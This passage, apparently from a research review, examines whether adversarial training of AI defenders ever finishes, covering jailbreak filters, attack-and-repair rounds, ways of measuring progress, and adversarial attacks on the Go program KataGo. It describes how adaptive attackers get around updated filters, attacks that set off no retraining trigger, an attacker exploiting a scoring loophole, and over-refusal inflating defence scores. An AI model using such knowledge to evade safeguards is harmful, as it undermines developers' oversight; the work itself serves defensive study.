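Attackers can keep learning even if the system doesn't change. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes tests in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 50% of the time against an undefended agent, and two fixed defences lowered that rate only to 39.9% and 35.2%. Wallace and colleagues kept finding new threats as they scaled up OpenAI's automated attacker.

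A repair can give the attacker useful information. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes contests between AI agents over flaws in ordinary software. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. In one round, a test confirmed that the change had stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found a way around it. Many of these rounds belonged to the same continuing contests, so they are not 117 independent trials. The problem may be less severe for closed language models, since outsiders cannot read the changes, although they can still probe the new version.

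Unlike the theorems about filters, this argument depends on evidence about attackers. If new attacks became rare, a developer would have much less maintenance to do.

### Repairing attacks quickly

If attacks keep coming, a developer needs to notice them and repair the weaknesses they exploit quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how much protection a developer can gain from a few observed attacks. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model write up to 1,000 variations per strategy. They then trained a filter on these variations to screen prompts before the main model reads them.

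On average across three models, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell more than 240-fold. The success rate of attacks using altered versions of the strategies, which the filter had not seen, fell more than 15-fold. The filter refused only slightly more ordinary requests than before. Most of the benefit came from training on the variations. Attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter trained only on the original examples, and 1.3% of the time when it also trained on the variations.

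This result was promising, but Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions themselves, so they did not test attackers who study the updated filter. They also assumed that developers can recognize a successful jailbreak after it happens.

Later systems automated more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that flags prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. Its performance varied by 0.4% in either direction as it learned, which suggests it forgot little.

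*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system at the security company Sangfor that has two explicit triggers for reopening training. The first is that Sangfor's security team learns of a new jailbreak technique and collects at least 30 examples. The second is that software finds a cluster of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is unusually far from anything in the training data. Once a person confirms the trigger, AI models write and check about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. The system then trains a new filter on a selection of these and the examples it kept from earlier rounds.

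The new version is ready for use if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops no more than five points on any earlier one. F1 drops when the filter misses harmful inputs or blocks harmless ones. If two attempts fail, people take over.

A round took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of the 15 new threats Sangfor faced, failing only on an attack in a language for which the AI models wrote poor training examples. The manual process could handle only three or four threats a month, so its backlog would have grown by about four each month. Permanent maintenance works only if repairs keep pace with new attacks. Even then, a filter that passes Sangfor's test might not resist an attacker who adapts to the update.

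A trigger is also useless if an attack doesn't set it off. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, the text looked so ordinary that the filter never updated. AdaptiveGuard scored 18.8, while Sangfor's filter scored 99.0 after updating.

Scheduled retesting can catch attacks that set off no trigger. Suppose an attack appears at a random time, nobody reports it, and any retest would find it. If the developer retests every 30 days, the attack works for 15 days on average before anyone finds it. Retesting every week would shorten the time the attack works by about 11.5 days, while cutting the repair time from 90 hours to 16 would shorten it by only about three.

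Every update also needs regression tests, such as a rerun of Majumdar and Chavan's collection of past attacks. Sangfor's five-point limit serves the same purpose, but it compares each version only with the previous one, so small losses could add up over many updates. They have not so far, as the score on the first new threat fell only from 96.7 after its repair to 96.2 five updates later.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

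Since some attacks will get through, David C puts more emphasis on limiting the damage. He recommends ordinary software controls that don't rely on the model's judgement. One simple rule is that while a model reads someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who emails a company cannot make payments from its account, so an agent reading the stranger's email should not be able to either. He also recommends keeping detailed logs, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failures can give an early warning.

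Amer and colleagues give this approach some mathematical support. No algorithm can always tell from a program's text whether it will delete files. But a monitor that can see and stop every action only has to block the deletion when the program attempts it. Such a monitor can block exactly the forbidden actions, provided the developer can list them in advance. Listing them is difficult when the harm depends on content. For example, an email agent performs the same action whether it sends a routine reply or a resignation letter.

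In that case a person may have to check the message. OpenAI designed Atlas to ask users for confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email, and advises them to stay logged out of accounts the agent doesn't need. For coding agents, Willison (2026) supports isolated environments with restricted network access and no stored passwords or keys. These limits make agents less convenient, and confirmation helps only if users read what they are approving.

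### Deciding when to release

The phrase "never complete" applies equally to a carefully hardened model and an untested one, so a developer cannot use it to decide which to release. Developers can still make firm decisions about each version while training continues, as Sangfor's threshold of 95 shows. But that threshold concerns known threats, and developers also have to decide how much risk from unknown ones to accept.

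David C advises developers to assume that an attacker can take over the model, consider the worst that could happen with the tools it has, and avoid using a language model if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly assume that a model given untrusted text may output anything, including any private information it has received.

By this rule, a developer could readily release an agent that summarizes public web pages and has no access to private data or other tools. An agent that pays invoices would need stricter limits. If separate software caps its payments at $500 in any 24-hour period, and the company can detect a takeover and stop the agent within 24 hours, a takeover would cost at most $500 in payments. The developer can decide whether that loss is acceptable without knowing how often attacks succeed.

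Restricting a chatbot's tools is not enough if it could help someone build a biological weapon, because the answer itself is dangerous. Rapid repair alone is also not enough when a single output could cause serious harm, as Peng and colleagues warn. For such systems, Amer and colleagues recommend a policy that specifies a tolerated error rate, the expected use, the adversary, and who reviews mistakes. A developer who expects training never to end still needs evidence that the system meets that error rate, so they have to estimate the risk from undiscovered attacks.

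## How to tell which side is winning

Whichever end point a developer has in mind, they need to know whether the defender is getting stronger. The attack success rate in training can't show this by itself, because it depends on both sides. Suppose it stays at 30% for fifty rounds. Both sides may have stopped learning, or both may be improving at the same pace. They may also be cycling back to methods they had dropped, like the populations in matching pennies. A falling rate is ambiguous too, because the defender may be doing better only because the attacker has got worse. Simione and Nolfi (2019) point out that one side's score can rise this way in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, in which they evolved simulated predator and prey robots.

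Biologists call this the Red Queen effect. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen found that groups of species die out at a roughly constant rate, even as they adapt. He proposed that each improvement in one species makes life harder for the species around it, which then adapt in turn. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must keep running to stay where she is. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, found a way to check for real progress that biologists can't use on foxes and rabbits. They could test each generation against its opponents' ancestors.

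*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) distinguishes local progress against current opponents from historical progress against earlier ones and global progress against all possible ones. A developer who wants to call a system robust needs global progress, which nobody can measure directly.

### Success against the current opponent

The success rate in training shows only how well a side does against the opponents it trains with, and a side can improve a lot against them while remaining weak against others. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, trained some models against one fixed opponent and others against a growing population of opponents. They scored conversations so that a positive average meant harmful replies and a negative one meant safe replies. An attacker trained against a fixed defender averaged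 +10.02 against it, but −6.90 against a defender from the population. Similarly, the average for a defender trained against a fixed attacker was −9.65 against that attacker, but +7.43 against one from the population.

### Cross-play tables

A cross-play table shows changes in the attacker and the defender separately. The developer saves versions of both during training, then tests every attacker against every defender with the same number of tries. Each row shows one saved attacker's success rate against successive defenders, so a falling rate along the row means that the defenders have improved against that attacker.

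Ma and colleagues made such a table for conversations in which the attacker speaks several times. Its corners show what happened to each side in the later turns:

| | Untrained defender | Final defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 40% | Near 0% |
| Final attacker | 70% | About 10% |

The attacker improved a great deal during training, but the defender improved more, so the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to about 10%. A developer watching only that rate might have concluded that the attacker had learned nothing.

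A table can also show that apparent progress is not real. In the following hypothetical case, there are three ways to attack an email agent, and each defender resists only the method it has just trained against. Versions are numbered in the order they appeared.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Attacker 2 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Attacker 3 | 90% | 90% | 10% |

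During training, Defender 1 cuts Attacker 1's success rate to 10%. Attacker 2 switches methods and succeeds 90% of the time, until Defender 2 cuts that to 10%, and so on. Each new version beats the latest opponent, as it would in a real arms race. But in a real arms race, Defender 3 would also still resist the first two attackers. Here both succeed against it 90% of the time, so the next attacker can return to the first method.

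Real tables are harder to read. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) looked at 22 published plots of this kind from co-evolution experiments. Eight showed steady progress, four showed none, and the other ten were irregular patchworks, which some researchers had taken as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved rock-paper-scissors players and found that irregular cycles and random drift can both produce a patchwork, so they recommend checking which strategies the players used. For language models, that means sorting the attacks by method as well as counting successes.

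A full table for 100 attackers and 100 defenders, with 320 requests per cell, takes 3.2 million tests. Saving fewer versions reduces the number of tests but can hide a cycle. In one of Cartlidge and Bullock's experiments, a cycle lasted about 40 generations. Anyone who saved only every fortieth generation would have recorded the players at nearly the same point in the cycle each time, so the players would have appeared not to change.

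### How a rating conceals a cycle

A large table is awkward to report, so it is tempting to reduce it to one rating per version. The Elo system, which comes from chess, does this by assuming that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. If the attacker has rating $R_A$ and the defender $R_D$, then

$$P(\text{attack succeeds})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_D-R_A)/400}}$$

A 90% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 382 points. Suppose the developer of the email agent gives Attacker 1 a rating of 1,000 and rates each new version by its result against the latest opponent. Every version wins 90% of the time, so every rating is 382 points above the last:

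| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 1,000 |
| Defender 1 | 1,382 |
| Attacker 2 | 1,763 |
| Defender 2 | 2,145 |
| Attacker 3 | 2,527 |
| Defender 3 | 2,908 |

Attacker 1 beats Defender 3 in 90% of tries, although by these ratings it should succeed only about once in 59,000. The ratings could keep climbing forever while both sides cycle through the same three methods.

Calculating the ratings from the whole table removes the false progress, but all three attackers then get the same rating, as do all three defenders, and the formula predicts a success rate of 63% in every cell. A single rating per version cannot show that Defender 3 is strong against one attack and weak against two others.

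The result also depends on which attackers are in the pool. If the developer adds nine near-copies of Attacker 3, the average success rate against Defender 3 falls to 23% and the rate against Defender 1 rises to 83%, although neither defender has changed. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) makes the same objection to ratings from games, which give only a relative ranking and can mislead when A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C.

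### Old opponents and independent ones

Instead of filling in a full table, the developer can run a fixed panel of old attackers against every new defender. Because the panel stays the same, any change in its success rate beyond chance reflects a change in the defender. The panel would immediately expose Defender 3's weakness to Attacker 1. But it becomes uninformative once all its attacks fail. Ma and colleagues opened every conversation with a prompt from a fixed, human-written collection. By the end of training, the success rate of these openings had fallen from 52% to 1%, but the final attacker still succeeded about 10% of the time in later turns.

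Training on the panel makes it a worse test. Simione and Nolfi describe earlier experiments in which robots evolved against an archive of all past opponents. The robots kept improving against the archive but ended up less effective than robots that had evolved without it. Old attacks are still worth using in training to prevent forgetting, but the developer should keep some for testing only.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* recommends taking opponents from separate training runs. A developer could run the whole process five times from different starting points and test each final defender against the other four runs' attackers. If a defender does much worse against these than against its own attacker, it has probably learned defenses specific to that attacker. The test is still limited if all five runs start from the same attacker model, because their attackers may then miss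 the same attacks.

### Training a fresh attacker

A more demanding test is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker specifically to beat it. Let $S(A,D)$ be the success rate of attacker $A$ against defender $D$. The defender's worst case is the highest success rate that any permitted attacker could achieve, so for a fresh attacker $A'$,

$$S(A',D)\;\le\;\max_A S(A,D)$$

Testing a defender against a fresh attacker can prove that the defender is weak but not that it is strong. If the attacker succeeds 35% of the time, the worst-case success rate is at least 35%. If the attacker always fails, the worst-case rate could still be 100%, because a better attacker might exist.

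Exploitability is the gap between this worst case and the success rate at equilibrium. The equilibrium rate is usually unknown, so game theorists instead measure how much each side could gain by changing its strategy while the other stays fixed. Suppose attacks succeed 12% of the time in training, a fresh attacker reaches 35% against the frozen defender, and a fresh defender cuts the frozen attacker's rate to 4%. The attacker could gain at least 23 percentage points and the defender at least 8, for a total of at least 31. At equilibrium the total would be zero. The true gains may be larger because a stronger attacker or defender might do better than the ones tested.

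Timbers and colleagues measured how far such estimates fall short in games where they could also calculate the exact answer. Their method trains a new player to exploit a frozen one, and they compared it with a search that uses hand-written poker rules. The table gives the winnings each method found against two very weak players in simplified two-player poker, in units of the standard opening bet.

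| Frozen player | Trained exploiter | Hand-written search | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Plays at random | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

Each method found nearly all of the possible winnings on one player but missed about a third on the other. Since every result is a lower bound, a developer can run several kinds of attacker and use the highest figure rather than the average, which would understate what the best attacker found.

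A strong opponent may not be good at exploiting a weak one. In another small poker game, a program that played close to equilibrium beat a simple learned player by 0.72 points a game in each seat, or 1.44 in total. A player designed to exploit that player's weaknesses could have won 4.78. The equilibrium program won less because it plays to avoid losing to anyone and doesn't adapt to a particular opponent's mistakes. Likewise, a defender that withstands a generally capable attacker may lose to one that has studied it.

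The attacker's budget can also change which system looks better. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) reports tests of programs that play the board game Diplomacy. When the exploiters had only a few examples, two newly trained programs were harder to exploit than one that imitated human players. Against the best exploiters found, the comparison was less clear.

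Ma and colleagues report that exploitability, measured on their harmfulness scale, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 rounds. This is good evidence of progress. But nobody can compute an exact best response for a language model, so the 0.8 depends on the strength of the opponent they could produce, and a stronger one might have exposed more exploitability.

Even a perfect measurement of exploitability would not show how much training an attacker needs to win. Timbers and colleagues compare a chess program that loses only to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose to their worst-case opponent, so they are equally exploitable, but the first takes far more training to beat. This is a reason to record how a fresh attacker's success rate grows with its training budget. If the rate is still climbing when the budget runs out, the final figure is probably well below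 the worst case.

The fresh attacker should not be a copy of the one used in training, or it may start with the same tendencies. It doesn't need varied tactics, though, because one that succeeds is enough to reveal a weakness. Attackers trained against a frozen defender tend to settle on a single tactic, which is bad for training but acceptable here.

Each test also needs repeating. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, built a platform on which any attacker can face any defender. Three runs of the same pairing, each with 30 attacks, gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. The average was 13%. If each attack had independently had that chance of success, the probability of seeing no successes in at least one of the three runs would have been only about 4%. The attacker adapts during a run, so an early failure or success may affect all later attacks. In that case a new run would be more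 informative than 30 more attacks in the same run.

### Stopping when no new strategy helps

The double-oracle method uses best responses to decide when to stop. It starts with a few strategies for each side and computes the equilibrium of the small game they form. Each side then searches all of its possible strategies for the best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture. If either side finds a strategy that does better than its current mixture, the method adds it to the small game and repeats the process. The method can stop when neither side can improve, because the small game's equilibrium is then also an equilibrium of the full game.

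For the email agent with three possible attacks, it would go as follows:

| Step | Attackers in the table | Defenders in the table | Success rate at the table's equilibrium | New strategy that helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | Attacker 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 90% | Defender 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 50% | Attacker 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 90% | Defender 3 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 63% | None |

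The game isn't settled at step 3, but only the search for a new attacker shows this. Both sides divide their choices equally between two strategies, which makes the game look settled. The final answer is to choose among the three defenders at random, which holds every attacker to 63%, whereas defender 3 alone would allow 90%.

In this example, the method had to add every strategy. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) notes that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors, whose only equilibrium uses all three moves. But *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) reports that in many games the method stops well before it has added every strategy.

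No one can search every possible prompt for a best response. Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles, which instead use reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response. This is practical for large games, and Ma and colleagues based their language-model training on it. But the stopping rule loses its guarantee. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) warns that the learning step may not find a good response, especially in complex tasks. When training finds no new strategy that helps, a different learner or a larger training budget might still find one.

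According to *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), people usually stop training early in large games. This is risky because exploitability can rise from one round to the next, so the last population may be worse than an earlier one. The paper presents a version of double oracle whose exploitability never rises if its best responses are exact. Another version, which learns its responses, usually avoids such rises but can't guarantee it. A developer who has to stop early should at least compare several saved populations instead of assuming that the latest is the best.

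### Plateaus, budgets and held-out checks

Most developers train one attacker and one defender and need a simpler rule. A plateau rule ends the run when the attacker's success rate stops falling, for example when it has dropped by less than one percentage point over three checks. One difficulty is noise. If the true rate is 5% and each check uses 300 attempts, the measured rate will typically be off by more than a point. Distinguishing 5% from 4% with reasonable reliability takes about 6,700 attempts per check.

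The attacker may also be about to find something new. In controlled self-play experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped as the defender learned to resist one strategy, then recovered as the attacker moved on to another. Some of the strongest attacks appeared only late in training. The researchers regard the dips as a sign of healthy learning. If a plateau rule had ended the run during a dip, the attacker would not have found the attacks that came next.

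Shen and colleagues let the operator choose whether a contest ends after a set number of rounds, at a target success rate or after a winning streak. A short streak is weak evidence, because if each attack independently has a 10% chance of success, ten in a row will still fail 35% of the time. Their platform does not detect when a contest has stopped improving, but its report lists the condition that ended it. This is useful because a contest that reached its round limit may still have been improving.

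Held-out checks, which use test cases the defender never trains on, are necessary because further training can make a defender less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained image classifiers against the small pixel changes that Mądry and colleagues had studied. Attacks caused errors on 43.2% of test pictures partway through training and 51.4% by the end, even though the attack method stayed the same and the classifier kept improving against attacks on its training pictures. The classifier had fitted those pictures too closely, a problem known as robust overfitting.

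Keeping the best earlier version of the model was enough to make this standard training method about as good as a newer one with a reported error rate of 43.4%. More data can also help, and Balcan and colleagues cite later projects that improved robustness with unlabelled or synthetic pictures. Language models can overfit in a similar way, as happened when Liu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of attacks.

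A developer who uses held-out attacks to choose a version needs a second held-out set to report its attack success rate. Suppose 50 saved versions all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and the developer tests each with 300 attempts. The lowest measured rate will probably be around 6%, by luck. Similarly, if the developer picks the most successful of many fresh attackers, its measured success rate will tend to be too high until the developer tests it again.

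### Errors in the score

All these measures rely on someone or something to decide whether an attack succeeded. If the true success rate is $s$, the judge misses a share $m$ of real successes, and it wrongly counts a share $f$ of failures as successes, then

$$\text{measured rate}=(1-m)\,s+f\,(1-s)$$

Suppose $s$ is 2%, $m$ is 20% and $f$ is 3%. The measured rate is about 4.5%. If the developer then eliminates every real success, the measured rate falls to 3% and stays there. A plateau rule would end the run at a rate that looks too high, but further training could only teach the defender to avoid replies that the judge wrongly flags. A measured rate that is too low is more dangerous. If the judge always misses one kind of harmful reply, the measured rate can reach zero while an attack that produces such replies still works every time.

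The developer can estimate $m$ and $f$ by checking a sample by hand, but needs to repeat the check as the attacks change. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that errors in labels and rewards sometimes make a perfect score impossible in their tests. When they reran a set of human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, the one recorded success turned out to be a grading mistake.

Shen and colleagues reduce the judge's role by planting fake secrets, such as invented account numbers, in the system under attack. The platform can then check whether a reply contains a planted secret or one the model made up. They also had to correct their scoring, because an earlier version had no separate category for attacks that missed their goal but obtained some other secret. In one 30-round contest, the reported results added up to only 27.

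Another error is to credit a defence for stopping attacks that the model would have resisted without it. In one test, Shen and colleagues put a very simple filter in front of a language model, and all 30 attacks failed. The filter had blocked none of them, because the model itself had refused every request. When they put a similarly minimal filter in front of other models, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 70%. Evaluators can check for this error in adversarial training by running the same attackers on the model as it was before adversarial training.

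Over-refusal distorts the score more than any of these errors. A defender that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero in every cell of a cross-play table and against any fresh attacker. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes an experiment that guards against this by including ordinary, harmless instructions. Disguised harmless requests are a stricter test because they resemble the attacks the defender has learned to refuse. Without such a test, the less useful of two defenders can look like the better one, as with the defender Wen and colleagues trained against a frozen attacker.

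### What a claim of winning should report

A developer who claims that the defender is winning should report at least the following results, along with the threat model, the number of tries and the margin of error. The figures are hypothetical.

| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the training attacker | 60% | 2% |
| Highest success rate of any earlier attacker | Not applicable | 4% |
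| Highest success rate of attackers from separate runs | 88% | 9% |
| Highest success rate of five fresh attackers, each with 10,000 queries | 95% | 22% |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 97% | 95% |
| Real successes that the judge missed in a hand-checked sample | 4% | 5% |

This developer could fairly say that training had made the agent much harder to attack, with little loss of usefulness and no sign of a cycle. They could not say that attacks now succeed only 2% of the time, because a fresh attacker with 10,000 queries succeeds at least 22% of the time. If that rate was still rising at the 10,000th query, they should also say so.

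## Whether new attacks run out: the evidence from Go programs

If attacks on a system eventually run out, new attackers should stop finding them. In the most thorough test of this, researchers hardened a Go program far stronger than any human player and then trained new attackers against it.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones, usually on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, an open-source program created by David Wu, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses these estimates to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. A KataGo network from December 2023 needs only about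 64 visits per move to play better than any person.

### Why Go is a favourable test

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose Go for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* because robustness should be easier to achieve there than almost anywhere else. KataGo is so strong that a lack of general skill can't explain its defeats. An attacker can only make legal moves, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can write anything. Go is also zero-sum, so there is no obvious conflict between playing well and resisting attacks, and no equivalent of over-refusal. The rules determine who won, so researchers don't need a judge model.

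Even so, the scoring had a loophole. One attacker learned to prolong games until they reached the move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. At one stage, 59% of its training games ended this way. Counting these games as losses reduced the share to 22%, and penalizing them more heavily than any normal loss reduced it to zero.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a specific weakness in KataGo that developers could try to repair. The trained attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it before KataGo responds to the threat. This cyclic attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move and 72% when it used ten million, although the attacker loses to amateurs. People can easily learn the defence, which is to capture the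 small group inside the ring first.

### Three standards of robustness

Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways. In one, a program is human-robust if an opponent cannot lead it into a losing mistake that a competent person would reliably avoid. The program fails this test if a person could consistently turn its losses into wins, without hindsight, by taking over at moments chosen by an imagined observer who knows everything about the game.

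The second standard is the computation needed to train a successful attacker. For a defender $D$ and a chosen level $p$, it is

$$R_p(D)=\min\{\text{compute to train } A:\; P(A \text{ beats } D)\ge 1-p\}$$

where the attacker $A$ may use no more computation per move than the defender. Nobody can try every way of training an attacker, so an experiment can show only that $R_p$ is no higher than some amount. With $p$ at 50%, $R_p$ can never exceed the cost of training the defender itself, because an identical program would win half the games. If the attacker can copy the defender's parameters, the cost is zero. Tseng and colleagues therefore let the attacker query the network but not read its parameters.

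The third standard is how quickly the defender's results improve when it searches more. A robust program should be able to correct its own mistakes if it has more time to search.

### Training on known positions

KataGo's developer, Wu, introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions. Tseng and colleagues call this method positional adversarial training.

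The hardened program never lost to the original attacker. But retraining that attacker against the hardened program raised the attacker's win rate from zero to 92%, and took only 8% to 9% as much computation as training the defender had. Win rates depend heavily on how much KataGo searches, so the table gives the number of visits for each. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues' experiments.

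| KataGo network | Attacker | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |

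The May 2024 network had received almost five times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 one, yet it lost more often to the attacker trained against it. This doesn't prove the extra training did harm, since each network faced a different attacker. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the attacker trained against the December 2023 network happened to settle on a narrow method that was hard to improve.

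The gift attack was a new kind of attack. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but that move would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

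In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero over 200 games, and the existing cyclic attacker's rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. A developer who tested only these attackers would have thought both weaknesses were fixed. Tseng and colleagues then further trained the attacker that Wang and colleagues had trained against the May 2023 network, using 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day). That was less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days spent on KataGo, and it produced the 75% win rate in the last row.

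### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Hand-written positions cover only attacks that someone has already found, so Tseng and colleagues also tried repeated adversarial training. They began with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze the defender and trained the attacker to beat it, letting the defender search more as the attacker improved.

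Each defender soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on. With at least 16 visits, it could also usually beat every earlier attacker, partly because its training data still included games from all previous rounds. New attackers, in turn, could generally beat old defenders. A cross-play table of these results suggests that both sides kept improving, with no sign that either was cycling through old methods.

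The ninth defender was still easy to beat. Tseng and colleagues trained a ninth attacker against it, along with two separate attackers that had never played the earlier defenders.

| Attacker | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's | Win rate against the ninth defender |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker in the series | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Separate attacker, from an early version of the original | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
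| Separate attacker, from the finished original | 9% | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |

The first separate attacker started from a version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, but it learned a cyclic attack anyway. Within about 500 GPU-days, it was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to exploit undefended KataGo, so at that level of search, nine rounds of training had not made the program slower to exploit.

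### What a plateau rule would have concluded

Under a plateau rule, this defender would have counted as finished. It won about 97% of its training games throughout the ninth round. Even in the first round, its results levelled off after 14 of 61 GPU-days, and the remaining training did not produce the perfect record the researchers had hoped for.

The attackers' results also seemed to show that attacks were running out. The table gives the maximum amount of search the defender used in each attacker's training games. The researchers generally raised this number once the attacker was winning most games, so a low number usually means the attacker had made little progress.

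| Round | Attacker's training, in GPU-days | Most search by the defender, in visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 1,005 | 512 |

The ninth attacker, with about three times as much training as the eighth, could beat every defender in the series, even at 4,096 visits. The defenders from rounds 5, 6 and 8 had therefore been vulnerable all along, although after round 8 a developer could reasonably have thought that attacks worked only when KataGo barely searched. The researchers had limited the attackers' training in rounds 6 to 8 to save computation, and the attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 had probably become stuck refining poor methods.

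This also explains why the ninth defender's 97% was such weak evidence of robustness. The defender trained against the eighth attacker, one of the weakest in the series, and the plateau measured only how well it handled that one frozen opponent. The separate attackers overturned the result because they could look for whatever the defender had failed to learn.

Fresh attackers can also reach misleading plateaus. Both separate attackers stopped improving while they still lost nearly every game at 4,096 visits. A developer who used only those two might have declared the program safe at that level of search, although the ninth attacker wins 59% of games there. Tseng and colleagues found such progress hard to predict. The original cyclic attacker improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a method that worked. An attacker that started as a copy of KataGo made no progress in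 50 million training steps, though it was a far better Go player than any of the successful attackers.

### What the compute figures compare

The claim that an attacker needed only 5% or 26% of the defender's computation can overstate the attacker's advantage, because the defender's total includes learning to play Go. Of its 28,296 GPU-days, 21,681 went into teaching the 2022 version of KataGo the game. The other 6,615 went into the hardening, including training the attackers that the defender practised against. The first separate attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, about 21% as much as the hardening, so the attacker still has an advantage on this measure.

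Repairing a weakness took much less compute than finding it. Over the nine rounds, the defenders' training took 282 GPU-days and the attackers' took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A developer who already has examples of an attack can therefore respond with relatively little compute, but repairing weaknesses before anyone exploits them requires searching for them too, and an outsider needs only one search to succeed. Howe and colleagues found a comparable advantage for attackers in small language models, where the compute each side needed grew at different rates.

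### Many variants of one attack

Every attacker in the nine rounds used a cyclic attack, as did both separate attackers. The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. For example, the second attacker built a very large inner group, while the ninth usually built a small diamond. A person who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, because the same response works each time.

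KataGo did not learn that general response. It failed mostly because it generalised poorly within a family of attacks that the developers already knew about. Majumdar and Chavan's result for attack families assumes that finding one attack in a family leads to a repair that stops the rest. In Go, each repair stopped the variants seen so far, but others still worked, so the researchers were still working through a long list of individual attacks.

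This also undermines a Good-Turing estimate that counts all the cyclic attacks as one kind. After these rounds, it would put the chance of a new kind of attack at zero, yet the program still loses. A tester would have to group attacks by whether the same repair stops them, because attacks that look alike to people may not all be stopped by the same repair.

The defenders' resistance generalised somewhat. The first four became steadily better at resisting a cyclic attacker they had not faced in training, the one trained against the December 2023 KataGo network, but later defenders did not improve further against it. The ninth attacker also generalised, winning 36% of games against that KataGo network at 4,096 visits without having trained against it, so the two separately hardened programs still shared a weakness.

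Repairs can also lead an attacker to a different family of attacks. Wang and colleagues first trained an attacker that tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. This worked only when KataGo searched very little. They blocked it with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, then ran their attack method again and found the cyclic attack. The rule stopped the whole passing family because it prohibited the early pass itself, whatever position led up to it, but no such simple rule exists for judging whether a ring of stones is safe.

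### Changing the network's architecture

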